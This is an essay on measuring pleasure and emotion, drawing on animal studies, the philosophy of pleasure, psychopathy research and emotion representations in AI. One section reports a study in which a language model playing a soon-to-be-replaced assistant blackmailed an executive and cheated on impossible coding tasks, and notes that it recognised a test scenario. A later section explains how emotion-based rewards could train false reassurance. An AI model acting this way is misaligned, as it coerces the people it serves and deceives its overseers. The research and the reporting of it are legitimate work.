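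Reliability also doesn't account for errors that people make consistently. Someone who politely adds two points to every rating is perfectly reliable. If some people do this and others don't, a program could learn to recognise the polite ones and add two points to its predictions for them. It still couldn't score above 0.84 on reports with a reliability of 0.7, because the random errors would remain unpredictable. But someone who knew exactly how everyone felt would usually score lower than that, because some of the consistent differences between people's ratings come from politeness. The program could therefore predict the ratings better than that person could.

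### Liking and wanting

Choices, like reports, are an imperfect guide to pleasure, because people can feel strongly drawn to something that gives them little of it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) separates *liking*, the pleasure taken in something, from *wanting*, the pull towards it. Wanting in this sense is an urge that a cue can trigger, sometimes without the person noticing. It differs from a considered desire, so someone who sincerely hopes to give up a drug may still want it intensely.

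Much of the evidence comes from rats' faces. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, explain that rats, other primates and human infants share many facial reactions to tastes. Sweetness makes rats stick out their tongues and sometimes lick their paws, while bitterness makes them gape and shake their heads. In the 1980s, most researchers thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure, so a rat without it should have stopped enjoying sugar. Robinson and Berridge recount experiments on rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas. The rats never chose to eat, drink or pursue any other reward, but they reacted as positively as other rats when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued and ate more food without showing that they liked it more.

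Other brain mechanisms do increase liking. Murata and Berridge injected three drugs into a small area at the base of rats' brains, and each increased the rats' positive reactions to sugar. In a neighbouring area, none of the drugs increased these reactions, and one slightly reduced them. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the brain's liking circuits as small and fragile and its wanting circuits as large and robust, and suggests this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

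Studies of people have found similar results. Robinson and Berridge describe patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine. These patients seemed apathetic about rewards, but their ratings of how much they liked milkshakes were normal. Up to 45% of patients on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose or another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more.

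The separation is less clear in healthy people. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, gave 131 volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo. The volunteers squeezed a handgrip to earn chocolate milk or gentle strokes on the forearm. Both drugs reduced their effort for milk, but not their ratings of how much they wanted or liked it. With the placebo, the smiling muscle was more active for rewards people liked more, and the opioid blocker appeared to reverse this. That result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, though a separate analysis supported it. A researcher looking at effort, faces or ratings could have concluded, respectively, that the drugs affected wanting, pleasure or neither.

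*Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (Ferreri, 2019) reports that a drug the body converts into dopamine increased people's enjoyment of music, and a drug that blocks dopamine reduced it. Dopamine may therefore contribute to some human pleasures, even if a rat can enjoy sugar without it. The cocaine users' behaviour still shows that people can work for something without reporting any pleasure in it.

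### Why clicks are a doubtful measure of pleasure

A click shows that something attracted a person, which is closer to wanting than to liking. In *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, Ihssen and Wadsley (2021) found that wanting, but not liking, predicted how often people checked social networks. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) adds that clicks often reflect uncertainty or dissatisfaction, for example when someone opens a video because they can't tell whether it is good.

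The length of a visit has a similar weakness. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which either a deliberate or an impulsive system in a person's mind controls each decision to continue. If the deliberate system made every decision, longer sessions would usually mean happier users. But when the impulsive system makes some of them, a person can keep scrolling after they have stopped getting anything they value from it.

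*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared behaviour with stated preferences on Twitter, which ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying or lingering for two minutes. The researchers showed 806 users the system's picks mixed with the latest tweets from accounts they followed. The system's picks expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and users did not prefer the political tweets among them. Users reported feeling happier when reading the system's picks, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The ranking may therefore have selected for strong feelings more than for pleasant ones. Stated preference is not a pure measure of pleasure either, since someone may want to see sad news because it is important.

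### Mixed feelings

All these measures become harder to interpret when a person feels good and bad at once. A parent whose child is leaving home may be both proud and sad. On a scale from very unpleasant to very pleasant, the parent might choose the middle, which is also the right answer for someone who feels nothing in particular.

Psychologists disagree about whether mixed feelings are simultaneous. *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* (Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo, 2001) found that people questioned after watching *Life Is Beautiful*, a comedy set partly in a concentration camp, were much more likely to report feeling both happy and sad than people questioned beforehand. Psychologists who place pleasure and displeasure on a single scale can reply that people may switch quickly between the two emotions and combine them when they answer. The dispute matters less for a reading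 that covers several minutes, because a single average hides both emotions whether they alternated or overlapped.

The choice of measure can change what researchers conclude. In *Robust to Which Measure* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026), Ryan Sangbaek Kim describes an analysis of 351,734 written accounts of relationships, which tested whether more complex accounts were also more emotional. Kim first used the size of net valence, which adds up positive and negative sentences and lets them cancel out. It had almost no correlation with complexity (−0.061). Two other measures, which count the strength of each sentence before opposites can cancel, had weak correlations in the opposite direction (0.186 and 0.220).

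For example, if one sentence scores +0.8 and the next −0.8, their net valence is 0, the same as for two neutral sentences. Their average strength is 0.8, which distinguishes them from neutral sentences but not from two happy sentences scoring +0.8 each. A system can avoid both problems by scoring pleasantness and unpleasantness separately. To judge whether the experience was good on balance, it will still need to weigh the two scores against each other, but the weights will be visible.

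### What is pleasure?

So far, we have assumed that pleasure is one thing that reports, faces and choices measure more or less well. Philosophers disagree about what that thing is. On one account, pleasure is a *felt quality* that pleasant experiences share, just as experiences of red share a look. But a hot bath, a good joke and the solution to a puzzle don't seem to feel alike, and Schwitzgebel's question about whether joy has a single core applies to pleasure too. Ben Bramble, in *The Distinctive Feeling Theory of Pleasure* (2013), replies that the common feeling may be so faint and so widely spread through an experience that people don't notice it.

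On the other account, pleasure depends on an attitude. Chris Heathwood, in *The Reduction of Sensory Pleasure to Desire* (2007), argues that a sensation is a pleasure when the person having it wants to be having it for its own sake. This explains how such different experiences can all be pleasures, because the person has the same attitude towards each of them. Critics answer that it gets the order wrong: we want a hot bath to continue because it feels good, not the other way round.

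The desire in Heathwood's account is for an experience the person is having now. It can't be wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense, such as the urge to press a button for something the person doesn't yet have. If it were, the cocaine users would have been enjoying a dose whose effects they couldn't feel.

These accounts suggest different designs for a machine. If pleasure is a felt quality, the machine should look for a sign that all pleasures share, most likely in the brain. Researchers could train a decoder on pleasant tastes and touches, then test whether it recognises the pleasure of music or of solving a puzzle. If it failed on every new kind of pleasure, that would be some evidence against a shared quality, or at least against one that scanners can detect. If pleasure is an attitude, pleasures need not share a sign. The machine should then look for evidence that the person welcomes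 the experience, and the best label might be their answer to "Would you like this to go on, just for how it feels?"

Some patients on morphine say that they still feel pain but no longer mind it. A machine that detected only pain intensity would classify them as suffering. On the attitude account, they aren't suffering, because they no longer want the sensation to stop. A defender of felt qualities can agree, by saying that the sensation has lost only its unpleasantness. Both accounts therefore give a reason not to treat a measure of pain intensity as a measure of displeasure.

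### Those who cannot tell us

Infants, people with advanced dementia and animals can't say what they feel, so observers have to rely on outward signs. Facial reactions to taste are among the best studied. Yet newborns with almost no cerebral cortex and rats whose brainstem is disconnected from the rest of the brain can produce many of the same expressions, so an expression alone doesn't prove conscious pleasure. Robinson and Berridge put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the reaction rather than the conscious feeling. In intact animals, though, the reactions are more than fixed reflexes. Rats trained to associate a sweet taste with something unpleasant gaped at the taste they had previously liked.

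Carers often assess pain in people with dementia using checklists they complete by watching the person. In *Pain Assessment in Dementia* (2017), Atee, Hoti and colleagues tested a phone app that analyses the face for signs of pain and asks a carer about the person's voice, movement and behaviour. Its scores correlated at 0.88 with those from an older checklist, the Abbey Pain Scale. This is good evidence that the app could replace the checklist. But if carers using the checklist tend to mistake fear or confusion for pain, an app that agrees with it so closely probably makes many of the same mistakes.

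Animal researchers have scales that score pain from the face alone. *Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain in the Laboratory Mouse* (Langford, Bailey and colleagues, 2010) introduced the Mouse Grimace Scale. Observers score five features from 0 to 2: narrowed eyes, a bulging nose, bulging cheeks, and changes in ear and whisker position. The researchers developed the scale by comparing images of mice before and after procedures they expected to hurt, such as an injection of dilute acid into the abdomen.

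In *A Deep Neural Network to Assess Spontaneous Pain from Mouse Facial Expressions*, Tuttle, Molinaro and colleagues (2018) automated the scale by training an image-recognition network on mouse faces that people had already scored. The network separated "pain" from "no pain" with 94% accuracy, and its scores on a new set of images had a correlation of 0.75 with human scores. Both figures measure agreement with human judgements. In a test that depended less on those judgements, the network found pain more often in images of mice that had just had abdominal surgery than in images of mice that had had a sham operation or been given a painkiller after surgery.

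Pleasure is harder to test in this way because no standard drug removes it and leaves everything else unchanged. Studies that include pleasant feelings therefore tend to assume what is felt from the situation. *Classification of Pig Calls Produced from Birth to Slaughter* (Briefer, Sypherd and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,414 calls from 411 pigs and labelled each call positive or negative according to what was happening at the time. Suckling and huddling with other piglets counted as positive, for example, and castration, fights and isolation as negative. A neural network matched these labels 91.5% of the time. A simpler statistical method, designed to account for repeated calls from the same animals, matched them 61.7% of the time, compared with 50.5% by chance.

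The network may have found more complex patterns in the calls, or it may also have used clues such as background noise or the voices of individual pigs. Even if it used only the emotional content of the calls, its labels came from the researchers' beliefs about which situations pigs enjoy. Those beliefs are reasonable, since pigs seek out some of these situations and try to escape others, and nobody seriously doubts that castration hurts. But they are less certain for an individual call. If other piglets were squashing one in the huddle, its call would still be labelled as content, and recognising its distress would count as an error.

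The film-clip labels in some EEG studies have the same weakness, but human viewers can correct a wrong label if asked.

### Combining measures that fail in different ways

Researchers can combine these flawed measures instead of treating one as the truth. If two measures tend to fail for different reasons, their agreement is better evidence than either alone. Suppose that pleasure and displeasure are equally common, and that a private rating and a facial-muscle reading each identify the right one 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they will be right in 64 out of 68 cases, or 94%. But if they always make the same mistakes, they will still be right only 80% of the time when they agree. A second rating on the same form therefore adds less evidence than a measure that politeness or poor memory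 can't affect.

With three measures, researchers can estimate how closely each one tracks something that none of them observes directly. Suppose that ratings and facial muscles correlate at 0.56, ratings and a brain decoder at 0.48, and facial muscles and the decoder at 0.42. If their errors are independent, the correlation between the ratings and whatever all three have in common is:

√(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.80

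The same method gives 0.70 for the muscles and 0.60 for the decoder. The method doesn't need a perfect record of the feeling, but it can't show that the common factor is pleasure. If the pleasant pictures in the experiment were also the brighter ones, all three measures might partly reflect brightness.

Researchers can check for this by changing one thing at a time. A measure of pleasure should stay about the same when people become more excited without enjoying themselves more, and it should change when people eat so much of a food that it goes from delicious to sickening. A measure of pain should fall after a painkiller, as the mouse scores did, though researchers also need to make sure the drug isn't simply relaxing the face. If effort changes and ratings don't, as in the handgrip experiment, averaging the two would hide the most useful finding, that they may be measuring different things.

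People who can speak can privately rate their feelings at the time, and those ratings can connect this common factor to pleasure. A pig or a newborn can't give ratings, so researchers have to assume that a sign that accompanies pleasure in people who can report it means the same in those who can't. That assumption is better supported when similar brain circuits produce the sign in both groups and when the sign responds similarly to sweetness, injury and painkillers. The evidence is stronger for pain and sweet tastes than for quieter pleasures such as contentment, which has no well-established facial expression.

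## Must a machine feel in order to recognise feeling, or to care about it?

A machine can recognise some emotions without having any. A word list presumably feels nothing, yet its estimates matched people's own valence ratings better than chance. But a machine without feelings might lack something people use to read one another. It might also be unable to care about the feelings it recognises.

### Do people read emotions by re-creating them?

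*Simulation* theories hold that people recognise an emotion partly by reproducing it in themselves. Holland, O’Connell and Dziobek (2020), in *Facial mimicry, empathy, and emotion recognition*, trace the idea to the philosopher Theodor Lipps, who proposed it in 1907. In a common version, when you see someone smile, your own smiling muscles contract slightly. Feedback from those muscles makes you feel a little happier, and that feeling helps you interpret the smile.

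According to *inference* theories, observers work out the emotion from cues and background knowledge, and any copying comes afterwards. People make matching facial movements even when they hear emotional sounds and have no face to copy, which supports this view. A simulation theorist could reply that the sound evokes the emotion directly and the emotion then moves the listener's face.

Researchers have tested simulation by preventing mimicry, for instance by having people hold a pen in their mouths. In some experiments this made people worse at recognising happy faces or telling genuine smiles from false ones. The evidence is less secure for the feedback step, in which moving the face changes a person's own feelings. Seventeen laboratories failed to reproduce a basic version of this effect, though a later meta-analysis of 138 studies found that it was small but stable. Such a small change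 in a person's own feelings might not help much with recognising someone else's feelings.

Holland and colleagues pooled 28 studies to test whether people who mimic faces more are also more empathic or better at recognising emotions. All the studies measured mimicry with electrodes on the facial muscles. Mimicry had a correlation of 0.19 with empathy across 23 studies, so it accounted for less than 4% of the variation in empathy between people. Its correlation with recognition was −0.06 across nine studies and not statistically significant. Those nine studies had only a 29% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2, and their results varied widely, so a modest link could still exist.

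These results make it unlikely that some people read emotion better mainly because they mimic more. Simulation could still matter, because people might simulate emotions in the brain without moving their faces, or might all rely on mimicry to a similar degree. But sharing other people's feelings doesn't seem to help much either. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* describes weak or inconsistent links between this sharing and how accurately people recognise expressions. Understanding other people's perspectives had a small positive link with accuracy across 38 studies and 13,082 people.

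Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built a machine version of simulation. Each simulated agent has an energy level, which a fixed network turns into five visible numbers that serve as its facial expression. The agent learns to infer energy from expression by comparing its own energy with its own expression. It then uses what it has learned to infer its partner's energy from its partner's expression.

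The method works because the researchers gave both agents the same expression network. A computer can't learn to read human faces this way, since its internal states don't produce human expressions. It has to learn from examples of people, and large language models are trained on text that contains a vast number of them.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. As the model processed the stories, they recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers for each piece of text. They averaged this activity for each emotion, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed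 patterns common in neutral text. The result was an *emotion vector* for each emotion, a direction in the model's activity that goes with that emotion.

The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The vectors also differed mainly along a line that resembled valence. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on this line correlated at 0.81 with the pleasantness ratings.

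The Tylenol example shows that an active vector needn't match what the user feels. To test whether the model also tracks other people's emotions, the researchers used dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. They found one set of representations for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly unrelated set for the other speaker's. The model used the same two sets whichever speaker was the human. It can therefore represent a user's sadness separately from the tone of its own reply. However, a model wrote the dialogues, so the test doesn't show how well these representations match real people's feelings.

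The researchers also changed the model's behaviour by *steering*, which means adding a vector to its activity or subtracting one. In one scenario, the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials without steering, 72% with the "desperate" vector added and 0% with the "calm" vector added. These trials used an early version of the model, because the final version was too likely to recognise the scenario as a test. In programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it.

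Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they are not evidence that the model feels anything. Someone who has never been seasick can understand seasickness, notice it in a fellow passenger and act on it. The patterns are also active when the model reads about a fictional character, so if an active pattern were enough for a feeling, the model would have to feel whatever it read about.

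### Are these functional emotions?

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that even "functional emotions" is too strong a term for what these models have. In their view, emotions have two core functions, which are to interpret a situation and to reorganise how a person deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They accept that Claude's vectors partly serve the first function, but argue that the vectors affect what the model writes in the same way as any other information in the text, without reorganising its processing. They don't require a body or conscious feeling, and would accept that a model had emotions if it showed sustained changes of this kind.

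They also object that each emotion in Claude has one consistent vector, whereas human brain activity varies between instances of the same emotion. This objection is weaker, because averaging 1,200 stories produces a single vector however much the individual cases vary. The vector alone therefore doesn't show that the model represents fear uniformly.

The objection about reorganisation is stronger, but researchers could test it directly. A language model's current activity affects how much weight it gives to each earlier part of the text, so a "fear" vector might narrow its attention to threats. Sofroniew and colleagues mainly measured what the model wrote and chose, but they also found that the vectors persist little on their own and mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words.

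*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the vectors may track situations that people happen to describe in emotional language. "Desperate" might then mean something like "running out of options". One piece of evidence is that adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more without making its writing sound desperate. This isn't conclusive, since people can also act on desperation while sounding calm.

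A machine that represents only a person's situation might recognise their emotions almost as well as one that represents the emotions themselves, because most people feel bad when they run out of options. It would misread people who react unusually, such as someone who is relieved to lose their job.

### From words to faces

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, tested whether the emotion concepts that models use for text also work for pictures. In three fairly small models that accept both text and images, they derived one vector for each of six emotions from stories and another from images, mostly of faces. They then compared each emotion's two vectors within each model using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was only 0.15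 to 0.31.

Despite the low similarity, adding a vector for an emotion derived from stories while a model processed a face made the model more likely to identify that emotion, much as adding a vector derived from images did. Steering one model changed its judgement of emotion for 47% of the faces in one collection, but its judgement of gender for only 2%. Removing the emotion vectors from the models' activity impaired their recognition of emotions much more than removing random directions did. So the models use these representations to recognise emotions in faces, and what they learn from text can affect how they interpret images.

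Valence was also more stable than arousal across the sets of stories and images. This is encouraging for telling pleasure from displeasure, although the labels in the face collections come from third parties. The relationships between emotions were noticeably different in RAF-DB, a widely used face collection, where disgust was closer to happiness. A model trained mainly on such images might be worse at separating pleasant from unpleasant faces.

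None of this requires the model to be in the state it recognises. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, describes one reading in which emotion vectors are evidence only of what models have learned to imitate. Imitating how people understand emotions could be enough for a model to recognise them.

### Recognition without concern

Psychologists distinguish *cognitive empathy*, the ability to identify and understand what another person feels, from *affective empathy*, which is sharing the feeling. Neither is quite the same as concern. A passenger who shares a crying baby's distress may move to another carriage, while a nurse may stay calm and do everything possible to help.

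Psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and antisocial behaviour, is the usual example of recognising feelings without caring about them. According to *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, a common theory is that people with psychopathy lack affective empathy but have normal cognitive empathy. This would explain how some of them can charm and manipulate others.

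Some evidence fits the theory. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy* found almost no correlation between prisoners' psychopathy scores and their scores on a test of recognising mental states from photographs of eyes (r = 0.09, not statistically significant).

Other experiments suggest that people with psychopathy can take another person's perspective but tend not to do so unprompted. In one, described in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, people watched clips of a hand being hurt while a scanner recorded their brain activity. When they simply watched, those with psychopathy had brain activity that resembled their response to their own pain less than other people's did. The difference disappeared when the researchers told them to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling. Similar brain activity doesn't prove a similar feeling,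 but *Rational, emotional, or both?* describes the same pattern in behaviour. People with strong psychopathic traits did about as well as others on tasks with instructions to take someone's perspective, and considerably worse on tasks without them.

But the separation is only partial, because psychopathy sometimes impairs recognition too. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, slightly larger in affective empathy. *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* cites another meta-analysis that found weak deficits in recognising fear, sadness and happiness from faces. Of the 33 studies reviewed in *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin’s role*, 13 linked psychopathy to lower accuracy.

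Some young people have similar problems. *Deficits in facial expression recognition in male adolescents* examined boys with conduct disorder, a pattern of persistent antisocial behaviour. Those with strong psychopathic traits were worse than the others at recognising fear, sadness and surprise. A child who often fails to notice other people's fear and sadness may have fewer chances to learn to respond to them, so poor recognition could contribute to a lack of concern for others.

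*An examination of autonomic and facial responses to prototypical facial emotion expressions* (Deming, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers still dispute how strong these recognition deficits are and what causes them. If the deficits are weak in adults, they are probably too small to explain a marked lack of concern. The evidence therefore supports a partial separation between recognition and concern, in which people can often recognise distress when they try but give it little weight when deciding what to do.

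This suggests that a machine might not come to care simply by reading emotions better. People with psychopathy also have feelings of their own and bodies that can be hurt, so giving a machine feelings might not make it care either.

### Does concern need a vulnerable self?

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) propose that a machine could come to care about what it does if it had to keep itself in working order. Living things do this through *homeostasis*, which keeps conditions such as temperature and blood chemistry within the limits needed for life. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mental expression of how well this is going. They suggest building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots could detect damage and would have to respond to it. They think such a robot would have something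 at stake and might develop an equivalent of feeling.

Self-regulation alone is not enough for a machine to feel or care. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) points out that a Roomba robot vacuum already regulates itself when it returns to its charger. Few people would conclude that it minds having a flat battery, let alone that it cares about its owner.

Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes Man and Damasio's two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". To make a feeling robot behave ethically, they would add "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others". They don't claim that a robot's concern for itself would automatically extend to others.

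In a later version of the argument, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, try to derive care for others from self-preservation (*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, 2025). They start with an agent that can be damaged and can die. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, it should keep as many future options open as it can. Other agents can increase those options by sharing resources and information, so it has a reason to keep those agents in good condition. It may even come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself.

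However, this gives the agent the weakest reason to help the people who most need help. The paper mentions care of the elderly as a use for such machines, but a frail person with dementia may have little to offer a robot and may be too unpredictable for it to treat as part of itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents may gain in the short term by restricting others, though they argue that this often backfires. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't test it in an experiment.

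### Agents that share food

In the simplest simulation Yoshida and Man ran, two agents each have either high or low energy. One of them, the possessor, controls the food and at each step either eats it or passes it to its partner. An agent's energy becomes high when it gets food. Otherwise, high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The possessor has a *drive*, a number that measures how far it is from its preferred state, and it earns reward by reducing this number. High energy adds about 0.05 to the drive and low energy adds about 3.

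If only the possessor's own energy counts, it should always eat, because passing the food brings it nothing and risks leaving it with low energy. In some versions, the researchers therefore added the partner's drive at half weight:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Suppose the possessor has high energy and its partner has low energy. The combined drive is 0.05 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.55. If the possessor passes the food and its own energy stays high, the drive falls to 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.08, so helping earns a reward. If both have low energy, the drive is 4.5. Eating reduces it to 1.55, while passing reduces it only to about 3, so the possessor gets a larger reward by feeding itself first.

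The researchers compared possessors that could observe the partner's state, possessors whose drive included that state, and possessors with both. Those that could only observe it rarely helped. Those with only the shared drive often passed food, but indiscriminately, because they couldn't tell when the partner needed it. Those with both passed it more selectively.

In a second simulation, the possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions and work out its partner's energy from the partner's expression. The table shows the average number of steps for which both agents survived.

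| How the partner's state affected the possessor | Trained to read expressions | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| As information only | 342 | 295 |
| Through the shared drive only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Learning to read the partner made little difference when the partner's condition did not affect the possessor's own drive. With a shared drive, even possessors that hadn't learned to read expressions kept both agents alive much longer. Yoshida and Man hadn't expected this and could not fully explain it.

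The experiments support Man and Damasio's claim that a feeling robot would need a link to the feelings of others. They count against the more ambitious idea that vulnerability produces care by itself, at least in such simple worlds. The possessors without a shared drive let their partners starve, though they had the same needs as the possessors with one. The researchers wrote concern into the shared drive, and the successful possessors learned only how to act on it.

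The experiments also don't show that helping requires feelings. The agents' "distress" is a number, and there is no reason to think they feel it. The motive to help doesn't depend on the possessor's own needs either. In the simplest world, a possessor whose drive included only its partner's energy would pass the food at every step until it starved. It would need to look after itself only so that it could go on helping. A machine might therefore care without feeling anything, if caring means letting someone's welfare guide what one does. But if caring also means minding how the other person fares, it requires feeling by definition, and we can't tell from the agents' behaviour whether they feel anything.

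The agents also had an easier task than a machine that looks after people. Each partner needed only food, expressed its need in the same way as the possessor, and could neither pretend nor refuse help. A person may smile while in pain, or want to be left alone when sad. To couple a machine to a human similarly, its designers would have to base its reward partly on a reading of that person's emotions, and a machine that misread a polite smile would then have no reason to help.

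## How could readings of emotion shape what an AI aims at?

A machine's readings of a person's emotions could affect what it does in at least three ways. We could reward the machine for the emotions it reads (emotion as reward). The machine could instead treat the reading as evidence of how well the person is doing, and try to improve that (emotion as evidence). Or it could get its aims from elsewhere and use the reading only to decide how to pursue them (emotion as information).

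### One sigh, three designs

Suppose a student asks an AI assistant to check the statistics in a thesis chapter. The assistant finds an error and correctly says that the student will have to redo a week's work. The student sighs in displeasure, and an emotion reader correctly gives the sigh a negative valence, −0.6.

If the emotion reading is used as the reward, this reply gets −0.6. Training adjusts the assistant to make the reward as large as possible, so replies like this one become slightly less likely. If "This looks fine" gets +0.5 in other conversations, that reply becomes more likely, even though it would leave the error in the thesis. Training might also teach the assistant to break the news more gently, which would be an improvement, but gentle bad news will usually get a lower reward than false reassurance.

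With emotion as evidence, the assistant tries to raise a hidden quantity, *w*, which is the student's welfare. It can't observe *w* directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible value and updates these probabilities as signals arrive:

P(w | signals, context) ∝ P(signals | w, context) P(w)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A value of *w* becomes more probable if it would have made the observed signals likely.

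Suppose for simplicity that the reply served the student either well or badly, and that the assistant starts out 90% confident that it served them well. People who have just lost a week's work often sigh either way, say 60% of the time if the reply served them well and 80% if it served them badly. After the sigh, the assistant's confidence falls only slightly, to 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.54 / 0.62, or 87%. An assistant that ignored the lost work might assume that well-served people sigh only 10% of the time and badly served people 60%. Its confidence would drop to 0.09 / 0.15 = 60%, and it might start to doubt a correct answer.

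When an assistant uses emotion as information, it already has aims from its training, such as being honest and helping the student produce a sound thesis. The sigh is a sign that the student is discouraged. The assistant can stand by its answer and offer to start on the corrections with the student.

### Learning from faces and bodies

Most attempts to build such systems have used emotion as reward or something close to it. Some early ones built on TAMER, a method in which a person watches a program act and presses one key to praise it or another to criticise it. The program learns to predict how much praise each action will get in a given situation, then chooses the action with the highest prediction. People press the keys often at first but soon tire of it, so researchers wondered whether facial expressions could provide the feedback instead.

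Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, recruited 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam and kept the data from 498 of them. Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes training a program to play a version of Super Mario Bros. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the program, and showed some a leaderboard ranking them against their family or friends. In fact, the programs learned only from the visitors' key presses, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult in a museum.

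The researchers later trained a neural network to tell praise from criticism using two-second clips of the visitors' faces around each key press. On people who weren't in its training data, it was right 66% of the time for visitors who had neither the instruction about faces nor the leaderboard, and 78% for those who had both. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers then repeated the training in simulation, replacing the key presses with the network's predictions. In three of the four groups, the resulting programs played only a little better than programs trained on random feedback. In the group with 78% accuracy, they scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 for programs that received the correct praise or criticism every time.

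An emotion reader with 78% accuracy can still help a program learn. If praise counts as +1 and criticism as −1, an action that always deserves praise will average 0.78 − 0.22 = +0.56, and one that always deserves criticism will average −0.56. The better action still scores higher on average, so random misreadings mainly slow learning down. Misreadings that depend on what the program does are more serious. If people smile politely at a particular kind of mistake and the reader takes the smiles for praise, further training will make that mistake more common.

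The museum study also made faces easier to read than they would be in everyday life. Visitors who thought their expressions mattered tended to exaggerate them, so a smile was partly a deliberate signal, like a key press. The researchers used only the moments when visitors pressed a key, so the network never had to distinguish smiles about the game from unrelated ones.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to have an AI learn from people's spontaneous reactions. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research, but paid them in proportion to the taxi's earnings so that they would care about each event. They then trained a neural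 network to predict which of the three events had occurred from the participants' facial and head movements.

The six researchers first tried to rank the events from best to worst themselves by watching the viewers' faces beside a display that hid what the objects were. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, they averaged 0.21, and only one of them did significantly better than chance. The network also did significantly better than chance on recordings it had not seen, although these showed the same 17 people.

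In a live test with ten new people, the taxi started with all possible rankings equally likely. It updated these probabilities as the viewers reacted and drove according to the most probable ranking. It earned more than a randomly driven taxi in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven the ranking it ended up rating most probable led to the best possible driving. There are only six ways to rank three events, so luck could explain some of this.

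The researchers also tested the network on a robot sorting drinks cans from other objects, with 14 of the original viewers watching. They averaged the network's scores across viewers and used them to rank eight recordings of the robot from best to worst. This ranking matched the true one fairly well, at 0.70 on the same scale. The network's training on faces therefore carried over to a different task, at least for the original viewers. A household robot with one owner could not average across viewers to even out individual quirks.

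EMPATHIC also comes close to using emotion as evidence. The taxi used viewers' reactions to infer which events they wanted, then aimed for those events rather than for smiles. The payments fixed what each outcome was worth to the viewer, so the researchers could teach the network how good and bad outcomes show on a face. Outside the laboratory, there is usually no such measure of what an outcome is worth to someone.

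Bodily signals could also provide a reward, and Cui and colleagues mention earlier work that used people's biomagnetic signals as feedback. Such signals are harder to fake than a smile, but many of them don't separate pleasure from displeasure. A program rewarded for raising skin conductance could succeed by frightening people, and one rewarded for lowering it might learn to bore them. Facial-muscle readings do separate the two, but a program would need many readings from each person. A watch would probably need the wearer's own ratings before it could provide a useful reward, and the program might then do better to learn from those ratings directly.

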